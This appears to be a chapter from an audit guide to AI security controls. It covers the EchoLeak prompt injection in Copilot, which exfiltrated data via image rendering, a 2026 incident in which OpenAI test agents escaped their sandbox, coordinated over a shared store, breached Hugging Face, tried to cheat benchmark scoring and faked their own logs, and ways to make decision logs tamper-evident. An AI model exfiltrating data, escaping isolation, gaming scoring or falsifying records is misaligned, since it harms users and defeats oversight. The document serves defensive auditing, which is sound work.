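A tool-call gate checks the actions a model proposes, but data can also leave in the model's reply. If a reply includes an image from the web, the program that displays the reply normally requests the image from its server, and the requested address can contain text that the model wrote. Whoever runs the server can then read that text. The gate logs nothing because the model called no tool. The accounts assistant's limit on email recipients would not stop this either, because no email is involved. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, lists this method as *LLM Response Rendering*.

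EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files and chats and adds what it finds to the model's context, the text the model works from. The security company Aim Security found that a stranger could exploit this by emailing an employee. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, its reply could send confidential data to the stranger's server without the employee clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, reports that anything in the model's context could leak, including the chat history and the files Copilot had fetched.

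### Dates, severity and exploitation

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said in an interview that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). He considered five months a very long time for such a repair. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, dates the final fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June 2025.

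The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. In the record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft scores its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database scores it at 7.5 (high). Both treat it as an easy attack over a network that needs no account or user action and exposes a great deal of confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also assumes that the damage can spread beyond the faulty component and that the attacker can alter some data.

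Nobody has reported a real attack. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists "No" for whether anyone had exploited the flaw, and Aim knew of no affected customers. The advisory does not explain how Microsoft reached that answer or which records it searched, so outsiders have to take it on trust. For an auditor, the controls were deficient whether or not an attacker found the flaw first.

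### Which controls held

Several controls stood between the email and the stranger's server.

| Control | Layer | What it was meant to stop | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Input | Emails with hidden instructions reaching the model | No |
| Employee's access rights | Input | Copilot reading files the employee may not read | Apparently yes |
| Removal of outside links and images | Output | Replies that point to outside websites | No |
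| List of approved hosts | Output | The browser loading images from other servers | Partly |
| Source references | Output | Documents influencing a reply without the employee knowing | No |

The injection filter was a machine-learning model, like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Ravia thinks such filters are hard to train because there are few good collections of real injection attempts.

Accounts differ on whether the attack bypassed access controls. Goldman writes that it bypassed protections meant to ensure that only users can reach their own files. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so the access check worked as specified. On their account, the weakness was in the design, because no effective rule kept a stranger's email out of the same context as confidential files. They class this as a breach of least privilege, the principle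 that each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

The list of approved hosts was enforced as written and blocked direct requests to the researchers' server. It still failed in its purpose, because the researchers found a way to get data out.

Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft's blocks failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". Unpredictability fits the injection filter's failure, but it fits the failures of the link removal and the host list less well, because both were ordinary software and failed on cases their fixed rules did not cover. A tester could have found those cases without using a language model.

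Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to controls in NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53, including input validation, least privilege, limits on information flow and protection of the network boundary. An auditor would not have needed a new AI standard to look for these controls.

The risk was also known before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that a researcher reported in February 2024. A phishing email could make Copilot find sensitive data in the inbox and put it in a link, which sent the data out if the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim found EchoLeak. Commenting on EchoLeak, Willison said that similar leaks had already appeared in a dozen products.

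### Planting a reply in the renderer

The renderer is the software that turns the model's reply into what the user sees. An auditor can run a direct control test on it by planting a reply:

1. Set up a web server that is not on the approved list and have it record every request.
2. Write a reply that includes an image from that server, with a unique, harmless code in the image's address.
3. Insert the reply at the point where the model's answers normally enter the display software.
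4. Open the reply as an ordinary user would, without clicking anything.
5. Search the records of the server, the browser and the company's network for the code.

If the code reaches the server, the output layer has failed. The auditor should also plant a reply with an image from an approved host. That image should load and appear in the browser's record. If it doesn't, a clean result may only mean that the test page displays no images or that the browser wasn't recording.

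A test with a single planted reply might well have missed EchoLeak. The host list stopped direct requests to unapproved servers, so the server's record could have been empty even though the link removal had failed. A model's refusal can hide a broken payment gate in the same way. The auditor therefore has to check the two controls separately. To test the link removal, the auditor checks the reply for the outside address just before it reaches the screen. To test the host list, the auditor bypasses the link removal on a test copy and looks for requests.

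The auditor also needs to test replies containing each form of link and image that the renderer accepts, using its code or documentation to find them all. The auditor should review the list of approved hosts too. For each host, the company should be able to say why it is on the list, who approved it and whether an outsider could obtain data sent to it. If nobody knows what a host does with the requests it receives, the auditor has no basis for treating it as safe.

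The same reply can also behave differently depending on where it appears. The security firm AppSec Labs publishes a test case that covers the chat window, summary panels, notifications, exported documents and emails separately. Steering the model into producing the links and images, as this test does, exercises more of the product than planting a reply, but it works only if the model produces them.

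It also matters where the auditor looks for the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could make the agent request an attacker's web address with data from the inbox included in it. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's devices might have recorded nothing. A company that searched only its own network records could have concluded that no data had left.

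The destination server's log avoids that problem because it records whatever arrives, by any route. It doesn't show attempts that a control blocked on the way, which are also useful evidence. If the browser's record shows a blocked request to the test server, the auditor knows the link removal failed and the host list worked. If neither record shows anything, the link removal probably worked, provided the approved image loaded.

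Once a company has these tests, it can rerun them with every release with little effort. There was still reason to do so a year after EchoLeak, in June 2026, when The Next Web reported that the security firm Varonis had found SearchLeak. This flaw in Copilot's enterprise search could have sent out emails, calendar entries and indexed files after a single click on a genuine Microsoft link. Rerunning the original EchoLeak attack would show only that Microsoft had fixed that attack. Tests for each form of link, each display and each host are more likely to catch the next variant, although they might have missed SearchLeak too, because it started from a link rather than an email.

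### Asking for a document without permission

The auditor can test the access rights just as directly. They write a document about an invented project, include a unique code, and give only one user permission to read it. A second user then asks Copilot about the project. The document should never enter the model's context.

As SC World recommends, the auditor should confirm that the system blocks the document before it assembles the context. Copilot's answer is poor evidence of this, because the model may have received the document and left it out of the reply. The auditor needs a record of what the model received, and OWASP describes a suitable one in *Input threats*. For each request, the system logs the identifier and hash of every passage it placed in the context, along with the user's identity and the filters that applied. OWASP advises against logging the passages themselves, because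 confidential text could also leak from the log.

The first user should ask the same question, and the document should then appear in the log. If it does not, the search may have failed to find it, and the second user's clean result is not evidence that the permissions work. The auditor can then withdraw the first user's permission and have that user ask again. A search system that keeps its own copy of the permissions may continue to supply the document until it updates that copy, and the test shows how long that takes.

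Copilot would probably have passed all of this in January 2025, if Reddy and Gujral are right that it respected the employee's access rights. The employee in EchoLeak was entitled to read the files that leaked. The auditor needs a different retrieval test to expose the design gap. The auditor sends a harmless email from an outside address to a test employee, asks Copilot a question that matches both the email and a confidential file, and checks whether the log lists both for the same request. The email needs no hidden instructions, because the auditor is testing only whether outside text can share a context with confidential text.

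A company may allow this mixing because employees want Copilot to compare a customer's email with the contract. It then relies on the output layer to stop the contract from leaking, so the auditor should ask for more evidence about that layer. Reddy and Gujral propose marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey anything between them. That may help, but it still depends on the model's behaviour. A rule in the search software that withholds certain files when outside email is present would be easier to verify, since its effect would appear in the log.

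### Microsoft's two kinds of defence

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft published *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, which distinguishes between probabilistic and deterministic defences (Microsoft, 2025). A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence uses the system's design to guarantee that a particular attack will fail, even if the model misbehaves.

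The probabilistic group includes Microsoft's written instructions to its models; Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request; and Prompt Shields, a learned filter that looks for injected instructions. The deterministic group includes access permissions, labels that restrict which files Copilot may use, and blocks on known ways of getting data out, such as certain images and untrusted links. For remaining risks, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

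Microsoft says it designs its products so that a successful injection does no harm, and that it does not depend on blocking every injection. Its later guidance tells customers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine both kinds of defence. This approach is sensible and makes the deterministic controls the most important ones to audit.

The "guarantee" covers only a particular attack, though, and only if the rule is correct and complete. EchoLeak got past link removal and a host list, both deterministic by this definition. Microsoft says that when someone reports a flaw, it also looks for variants, but EchoLeak showed that its rules still had gaps. As with the payment gate, an auditor can at least read such rules and look for gaps.

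User consent also offers limited protection here, because it covers an email that the user must send but not an image that loads without the user's permission.

Microsoft says that a company can stop Copilot from summarising labelled files. According to Ravia, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented EchoLeak, as far as Aim knew. Both could be true, because keeping some files away from the model reduces what can leak but doesn't prevent a leak. But a rule against summarising a file may still let its text into the context. The retrieval test can show whether it does, provided the auditor checks the log.

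### What an outsider can verify

Microsoft publishes a fair amount about its methods. It has papers on Spotlighting and on FIDES, a research design that tracks where information came from and restricts where it may go. Outsiders can send their own attacks to Prompt Shields, which Microsoft sells as a service, and count how many it misses. They can also download more than 370,000 attack prompts from a public contest in which over 800 people tried to beat injection defences.

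An auditor could combine the last two and measure how many of the contest's prompts Prompt Shields misses. The result would be limited evidence about Copilot, because Microsoft may have trained the filter on those prompts, it updates the filter continually, and its article does not give the version or threshold that Copilot uses. The FIDES paper is evidence that the design can work, but Microsoft presents FIDES as research towards future defences and does not claim that Copilot runs it.

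The advisories contain even less that anyone could test. The one for EchoLeak describes the flaw in a single sentence and states that Microsoft has fully mitigated it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for SearchLeak, uses the same wording about the fix. Neither describes the fix or the tests that followed it. The EchoLeak record has only a dash in place of the affected version, so customers cannot confirm the fix by comparing version numbers.

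Microsoft has also written that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours that people had reported in Copilot. This is evidence about the reported attacks, but similar attacks might still work. It would be more useful with a list of the variants Microsoft tried, the displays it tried them in and the dates.

A customer can run part of the retrieval test alone, with a coded document and two employee accounts. The access control has failed if the code appears in the second employee's answer, but the customer learns little if it doesn't, because only Microsoft can see whether the document entered the context. The renderer test is limited in the same way, because a customer can ask Copilot to write a reply with an outside image but cannot insert one into Microsoft's software. An auditor who needs to reach a conclusion about either control has to get access from Microsoft or rely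 on someone who had it.

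## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: evidence that a test environment is isolated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders learned much more about this failure than about EchoLeak because OpenAI published a long technical report and let independent reviewers read the agents' transcripts. The failed control, isolation, belongs to the action layer because it limits what a model can reach, whatever the model tries to do.

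The agents, which were language models connected to tools such as a command line, were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters and other safeguards it uses in its products. The isolation therefore had to hold against whatever the agents attempted.

### What the agents reached and who noticed

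Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process datasets for its users. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several other systems. Along the way, they used a customer's system at the cloud company Modal and a user's account at an organisation that OpenAI does not name.

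METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could cheat.

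Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking about its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

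| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a shared software store | An OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the takeover, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
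| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |

An auditor would have tested three claims about this environment: that agents cannot reach the internet, that they cannot reach each other, and that staff find out quickly if an agent does either.

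### "Agents cannot reach the internet"

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a sealed-off software environment, and controlled the container's network connections separately. Some tasks needed extra software, which agents could install from an internal package store. The store was supposed to ensure that agents didn't need direct access to the public internet.

On 9 July, the environment blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet, but the agent then got out through the store. An auditor who tested only direct connections would probably have concluded that the environment was isolated, even though it was not.

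OpenAI describes the intended design in detail but gives no results from connection tests run before the incident. It had evidence that the environment was not isolated, because agents had reached outside sites through the store on 26 May. When it rebuilt the store on 6 July, it blocked the vulnerable routes it had found and removed a shared credential. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed, but this did not rule out other routes. About 35 hours after those attempts, an agent reached a public website.

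The more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one escapes. If 20,000 agents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance of at least one escape would be about 86%. METR puts the actual number of agents in the tens of thousands, and an agent that found a route could share it with the others.

The extent of the agents' outside activity is still uncertain. OpenAI names or describes the other organisations it found, but METR's agreed scope did not include checking whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

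### "Agents cannot reach each other"

The evidence for this claim was weaker from the start. The agents ran in separate containers, but the containers shared a software store, and many used the same credential for it. METR believes the store was not designed to hide one user's activity from another or to stop users communicating. This was a design failure, since agents could leave messages for each other using the access OpenAI had given them.

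OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May. Staff who investigated the 27 June alert recognised that agents were using the store as a message board. The July rebuild erased the old messages, but agents were leaving new ones by 8 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, at the time of the rebuild, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the board's significance.

An auditor could have tested the claim without a model by writing a harmless code to the store from one container and looking for it from another. The second container should start after the first has shut down, because messages in a shared store can outlast the agent that wrote them.

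Nobody has a complete record of what the agents told each other. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the store. METR found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged files on outside services.

### "Staff are alerted when isolation fails"

On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the store to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. An auditor who counted only alerts would have recorded this as a success, even though the response did not contain the agents.

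The second alert came on 5 July, after the overloaded store had failed. By then, agents had held administrator control of it for about nine days. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs during this period and failed to act on them.

The alert that led to a full response, on 19 July, concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. It came eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access and eight days after they first obtained data from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports no alert caused by the attack on Hugging Face.

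The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Detection time therefore needs at least two measurements, one from the failure to the alert and another from the alert to containment.

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It says the expanded system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it expanded the system, so a drill with a new kind of escape would be better evidence.

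OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the software and written instructions used in its products. Like a refusal rate, this finding helps show how often isolation would have to work, but not whether it works.

### What METR could see

OpenAI brought in METR, which did the review with Redwood Research. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days across three visits, instead of the planned two days. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser to check key findings.

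OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the activity on 19 July. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, one at OpenAI's request. The questions covered the models, their instructions and their behaviour, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. METR's report is therefore good evidence that agents communicated and attacked Hugging Face together, but it contains no independent test of the isolation controls or the alerts.

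The Decoder reports that METR had earlier argued for a wider investigation, in which independent reviewers would establish which safeguards were active, whether training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower review could provide basic facts sooner.

The researchers could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, so they asked for it, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. In the PCAOB's terms, METR was a knowledgeable outside source that obtained much of its evidence indirectly. To test whether the data was complete, METR correctly started from the messages, picking 100 at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

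Two problems with the records were harder to solve. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control to edit or delete entries. METR thinks they probably did not, but cannot rule it out. METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent faked the record of some of its own actions. All the cases it noticed were small experiments, though more careful fakes would be harder to notice. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two organisations may have been looking at different logs, but an auditor would want the discrepancy resolved before relying on either account.

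METR had far too much text to read, so it used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. METR warns that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two critics of similar terms in a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies,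 argues that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. METR did talk to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The participant counts, the dates when agents first reached the internet and the times of the alerts all rest on OpenAI's records. The break-in is better supported because Hugging Face had its own records. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's software store and the account at the unnamed organisation before OpenAI contacted it about the credentials. The two companies identified the same address and account from separate records, which is strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack.

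### Anthropic's misconfigured tests and the Medicare portal

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models breach three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, at least three months before the disclosure.

A misconfiguration can mean that the live settings differ from the approved ones, or that the approved settings were wrong. Comparing the live and approved settings before each run would catch the first kind but miss the second, which a connection test might catch. Neither check would have helped OpenAI much in July, since its agents were supposed to have access to the software store and escaped through flaws in it. An auditor needs to know which kind of failure each piece of configuration evidence could reveal.

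In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme in June. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least one month and possibly nearly three months later. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited an Australian incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed information on a government website without authorisation.

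If an auditor had asked OpenAI in July for a list of known incidents, the Medicare case could not have been on it. An empty list is weak evidence that no incidents occurred unless the company can show how quickly it usually finds such failures. The auditor should also treat recent months with more caution than earlier ones, because the company has had less time to discover what happened in them.

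AISI had its own incident during a cyber test for which it had deliberately given the models internet access. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes what appears to be the same test and reports that researchers halted it after about an hour. To use that hour as a detection time, an auditor would need to know whether it began with the test, the model's first forbidden action or the alert.

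### Testing isolation from inside

The most direct evidence would come from planned connection attempts. The auditor sets up a server on the internet, then uses an ordinary program inside a test container to try to contact the server by every available route, including a direct connection and a request through each shared service. The program should also install an approved package to confirm that the container's network works. The auditor then checks the server's log and the error messages in the container.

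This would still miss routes that depend on an unknown flaw, as in July. The auditor can test for those by assuming that the flaw exists. For example, OpenAI could give the auditor administrator control of a copy of the software store, and the auditor would try to reach the outside server from there. If a separate firewall stops the attempt, isolation does not depend on the store being free of flaws. OpenAI's new design is supposed to work this way, with independent layers that hold even if an attacker takes over a service or a whole cluster of machines. OpenAI has published the design but no results from such a test.

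An absence of escapes in earlier tests is weak evidence that an environment is isolated. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents given more room to reason also tended to use the board more. A run with easier tasks or a less persistent model might have ended without an escape in the same environment.

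### Records outside the environment

The auditor also needs network records that the agents cannot change. A log on a machine inside the test environment is weak evidence that nobody can take over that machine. By 19 July, agents had obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, so records kept by the security software may also have been exposed. A firewall log stored under separate credentials would be better, and a tamper-evident record could reveal later changes.

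The log has to show which agent made each request. If many agents share one credential, logging the credential does not identify the agent. The auditor should start with the firewall's record of outgoing connections and match each one to an approved destination and a particular run. This includes connections made by the software store, which may be fetching something for an agent.

Configuration records show only whether a run started with approved settings. OpenAI's network rules varied by task, so a test on one kind of run doesn't necessarily apply to another. Before each run, software can compare the live rules, credentials and reachable services with an approved list and block the run if they differ. The auditor can check this by changing one harmless setting on a test copy and trying to start a run. The company should keep the result of every comparison, including failures, since a gap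 in the results may be the only sign that somebody skipped the check.

### Timed alert drills

To test the third claim, the auditor can make a harmless but forbidden connection without warning the staff on duty, then record when the connection happened, when the alert appeared, when a person responded and when the run stopped. In a second drill, the auditor should place a message where two isolated agents could both read it, because a company may detect internet access well but still miss communication between agents.

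OpenAI has set targets that make such drills easy to judge. When monitoring models' reasoning, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under these targets, staff would have paused the activity behind the 19 July alert by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. OpenAI is also working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

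Some drills should take place on weekends, because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. Drills also need to be repeated through the audit period. Even ten successful drills would leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, the same as for the accounts company's ten blocked payments.

Good alerts cannot replace isolation, because an agent may do serious damage before anyone responds. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in an NCSC statement about the summer's incidents that relying only on detection afterwards "will not be enough". He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for responding to the unexpected.

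On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the emerging challenges for companies building the most advanced models. Ministers announced related plans the same day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, AISI will work with the NCSC and a government department on ways to contain incidents involving agents. The government also intends to amend a cyber security bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, but many details are undecided.

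Records of near misses would be especially useful to an auditor checking isolation. OpenAI's alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the records already showed agents communicating and moving through the network. If a company has to record such an event and explain why it let the test continue, the auditor can examine that decision before anyone outside the company is harmed.

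## Decision logs and attestation: what a record can prove

Suppose the accounts company shows its auditor this entry from the payment gate's log:

`14 March 2026, 10:02:15 | BLOCK | Harlow | $4,180 | account not in supplier file`

Before relying on a log entry, the auditor needs to know who could have altered it, whether the gate wrote it before or after the decision took effect, and what the log leaves out. An engineer who can edit the log could have fabricated the whole entry, or changed ALLOW to BLOCK after a payment went through. The bank's statement would expose that change, but many other actions, such as reading a confidential file, leave no outside record, so the auditor has to rely more on the log.

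### A hash chain worked by hand

Hashing the same text always produces the same short code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on its content and the previous entry's code. Real logs often use SHA-256, which is impractical to calculate by hand, but a toy version with two-digit codes works on the same principle.

Each entry's number is its amount in dollars, plus 1 if the gate allowed the payment or 2 if it blocked it. The entry's code is the last two digits of the sum of that number and 7 times the previous entry's code. For the first entry, the previous code is 0.

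| Entry | Number | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow $310 | 311 | 7 × 0 + 311 = 311 | 11 |
| 2. Allow $4,180 | 4,181 | 7 × 11 + 4,181 = 4,258 | 58 |
| 3. Block $925 | 927 | 7 × 58 + 927 = 1,333 | 33 |

Suppose the second payment went to the thief, and an engineer later changes "allow" to "block" to hide it. The entry's number becomes 4,182 and its code should now be 59, but the log still has 58. If the engineer corrects the code to 59, the third entry's code should be 40, and the log still has 33. Deleting the second entry doesn't work either, because the third entry would then follow code 11 and its code should be 04.

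A program that recalculates the chain won't detect that the third entry was deleted, because the two remaining codes, 11 and 58, are both correct. It would also accept an empty log. If the engineer changes the second entry and recalculates the codes from that entry onward, the result is 11, 59 and 40, which is also a valid chain.

The toy function has an extra weakness, since adding $100 to a payment leaves the code unchanged. SHA-256 avoids this because cryptographers designed it so that nobody can, in practice, find two texts with the same code. But a log that uses SHA-256 can still have a missing ending or a recalculated chain.

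### Missing endings and recalculated chains

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) is a design for software that sits between a shared screen and an AI assistant and removes sensitive text. Its log links entries with SHA-256, and its checking function detects edited or reordered entries, but it also accepts an empty log or one that has lost its last entries. Negi and Beshane therefore do not claim that the log is complete or would survive a crash, and their claims do not cover attackers who control the machine that stores it.

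A tampering test can easily miss the problem. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test that altered a ten-entry chain in five ways, 100 times each, and detected all 500 changes. The deletion trials removed an entry from the middle, and none of the five methods removed entries from the end. The 100 repetitions also add little, because recalculating a chain is deterministic. Unlike the toy version, this log uses a hash function that needs a secret key, so only an engineer with the key can recalculate the chain.

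The usual remedy is to give the latest code to someone outside the company. If the auditor had received "three entries, last code 33" that day, neither the shortened log nor the recalculated one would have matched it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, signs the latest code at intervals or deposits it with a separate service. The interval determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. If the accounts company deposits a code every midnight, an engineer who acts at 11 p.m. can rewrite 23 hours of entries. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems deposit a code after every privileged action, which for the accounts assistant would mean after every payment.

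The auditor can test the log's protection like any other control. On a copy of the log, the auditor changes an entry, removes one from the middle, removes the last ten, and replaces the whole log with a newly calculated chain. The company's checking program should detect all four changes. If it misses the last two, it probably does not compare the log with the outside copy of the code.

### Whether the record came before the action

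Many systems answer a request first and write the log entry a moment later, because this is faster. If the server loses power in between, a payment, for example, may have gone out with no record of the decision to approve it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that neither a queue nor cryptography can remove this gap. A system that answers before saving anything cannot guarantee its evidence will survive a crash.

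Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, makes the order explicit. For each new request, it works as follows:

1. The engine applies its written policy to the request and takes the next number in a single sequence.
2. It adds a record to the log. The record includes hashes that identify the request and the exact text of the policy, but not the request's full text.
3. In its two durable modes, it waits until the operating system reports that the record has reached the disk.
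4. It returns the decision with a signed receipt.

The receipt identifies the request, the saved record, the record's sequence number and the key for checking the signature. A true/false field shows whether the engine waited for the record to be written to disk. In the faster "buffered" mode, the record may exist only in memory, and the receipt marks it as not durable. An auditor can therefore see from each receipt whether the record was guaranteed to be on disk, instead of relying on a general statement that the company logs all decisions.

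Every record with a durable receipt should survive a crash, provided the disk and operating system work as specified. When the engine restarts, it removes any half-written final record and stops if any complete record is damaged. It also checks that the sequence numbers have no gaps. If a write fails during normal operation, the engine stops instead of skipping that record's sequence number.

Saving the record first creates a smaller gap, because the gate may log "allow" and then crash before the payment reaches the bank. The entry is evidence only of the gate's decision. For evidence of the payment, the company needs a second entry, written when the bank replies.

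Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer, with four workers sending requests at once.

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second | Record safe once the answer arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million | No record |
| Signed receipt, buffered | 0.14 ms | 27,193 | Not guaranteed |
| Signed receipt, data synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 240 | Yes, if the disk works as specified |
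| Signed receipt, full synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 244 | Yes, if the disk works as specified |

Waiting for the disk made the engine about 112 times slower than buffering. Adding workers did not raise throughput, because all records join one sequence and wait for the same write. With eight workers, the median time doubled to about 32 ms, and the engine still handled about 243 requests a second.

This slowdown hardly matters for the accounts company. At 240 requests a second, the engine could record about 20 million decisions a day, and nobody would notice a payment arriving 16 ms later. It would matter more for a chat service that handles thousands of messages a second. The measurements come from one computer and one simple text-matching policy, with no network delay, so a company would have to repeat them on its own equipment.

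Receipts also help detect records missing from the end of a log. If the program that asked for a decision keeps a receipt numbered 3, the company has to produce record 3. This evidence is stronger when a different party holds the receipts, since an engineer who controls both systems could delete both the record and its receipt.

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 can group records into batches for a later audit. It builds a Merkle tree for each batch by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains that depends on every record. The engine signs this final hash, and an auditor can check that one record belongs to a batch of 100,000 with only 17 other hashes. Sealing a batch of that size took 97 ms.

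A signature proves only that someone with the key signed the statement. Beshane acknowledges that the key holder could keep two versions of the history and show each to a different auditor, or leave out records before sealing a batch. A whole directory restored from an old backup would also pass the checks. Preventing any of this requires an outside witness or clients who compare what they received.

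The project's history is another reason to test such systems. The paper on its first version described an advanced proof method and reported performance that the released software did not reproduce. The proof component was a dummy, and Beshane removed it from the second version.

### Events that never reach the log

A chain protects the entries in it but cannot show that the software wrote an entry for every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. *Mandato* (2026) claims that an auditor can verify completeness and integrity without trusting the operator. With only the log, its deposited codes and public keys to check, the auditor could confirm that no committed entry was missing, but could not find an action the software never recorded.

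PerceptFence has a small gap of this kind. In a test with every module running, its log recorded 23 events, while the test software separately counted ten writes to the assistant's memory. The log has no entry type for these writes, so even a perfect chain of its 23 entries would omit them.

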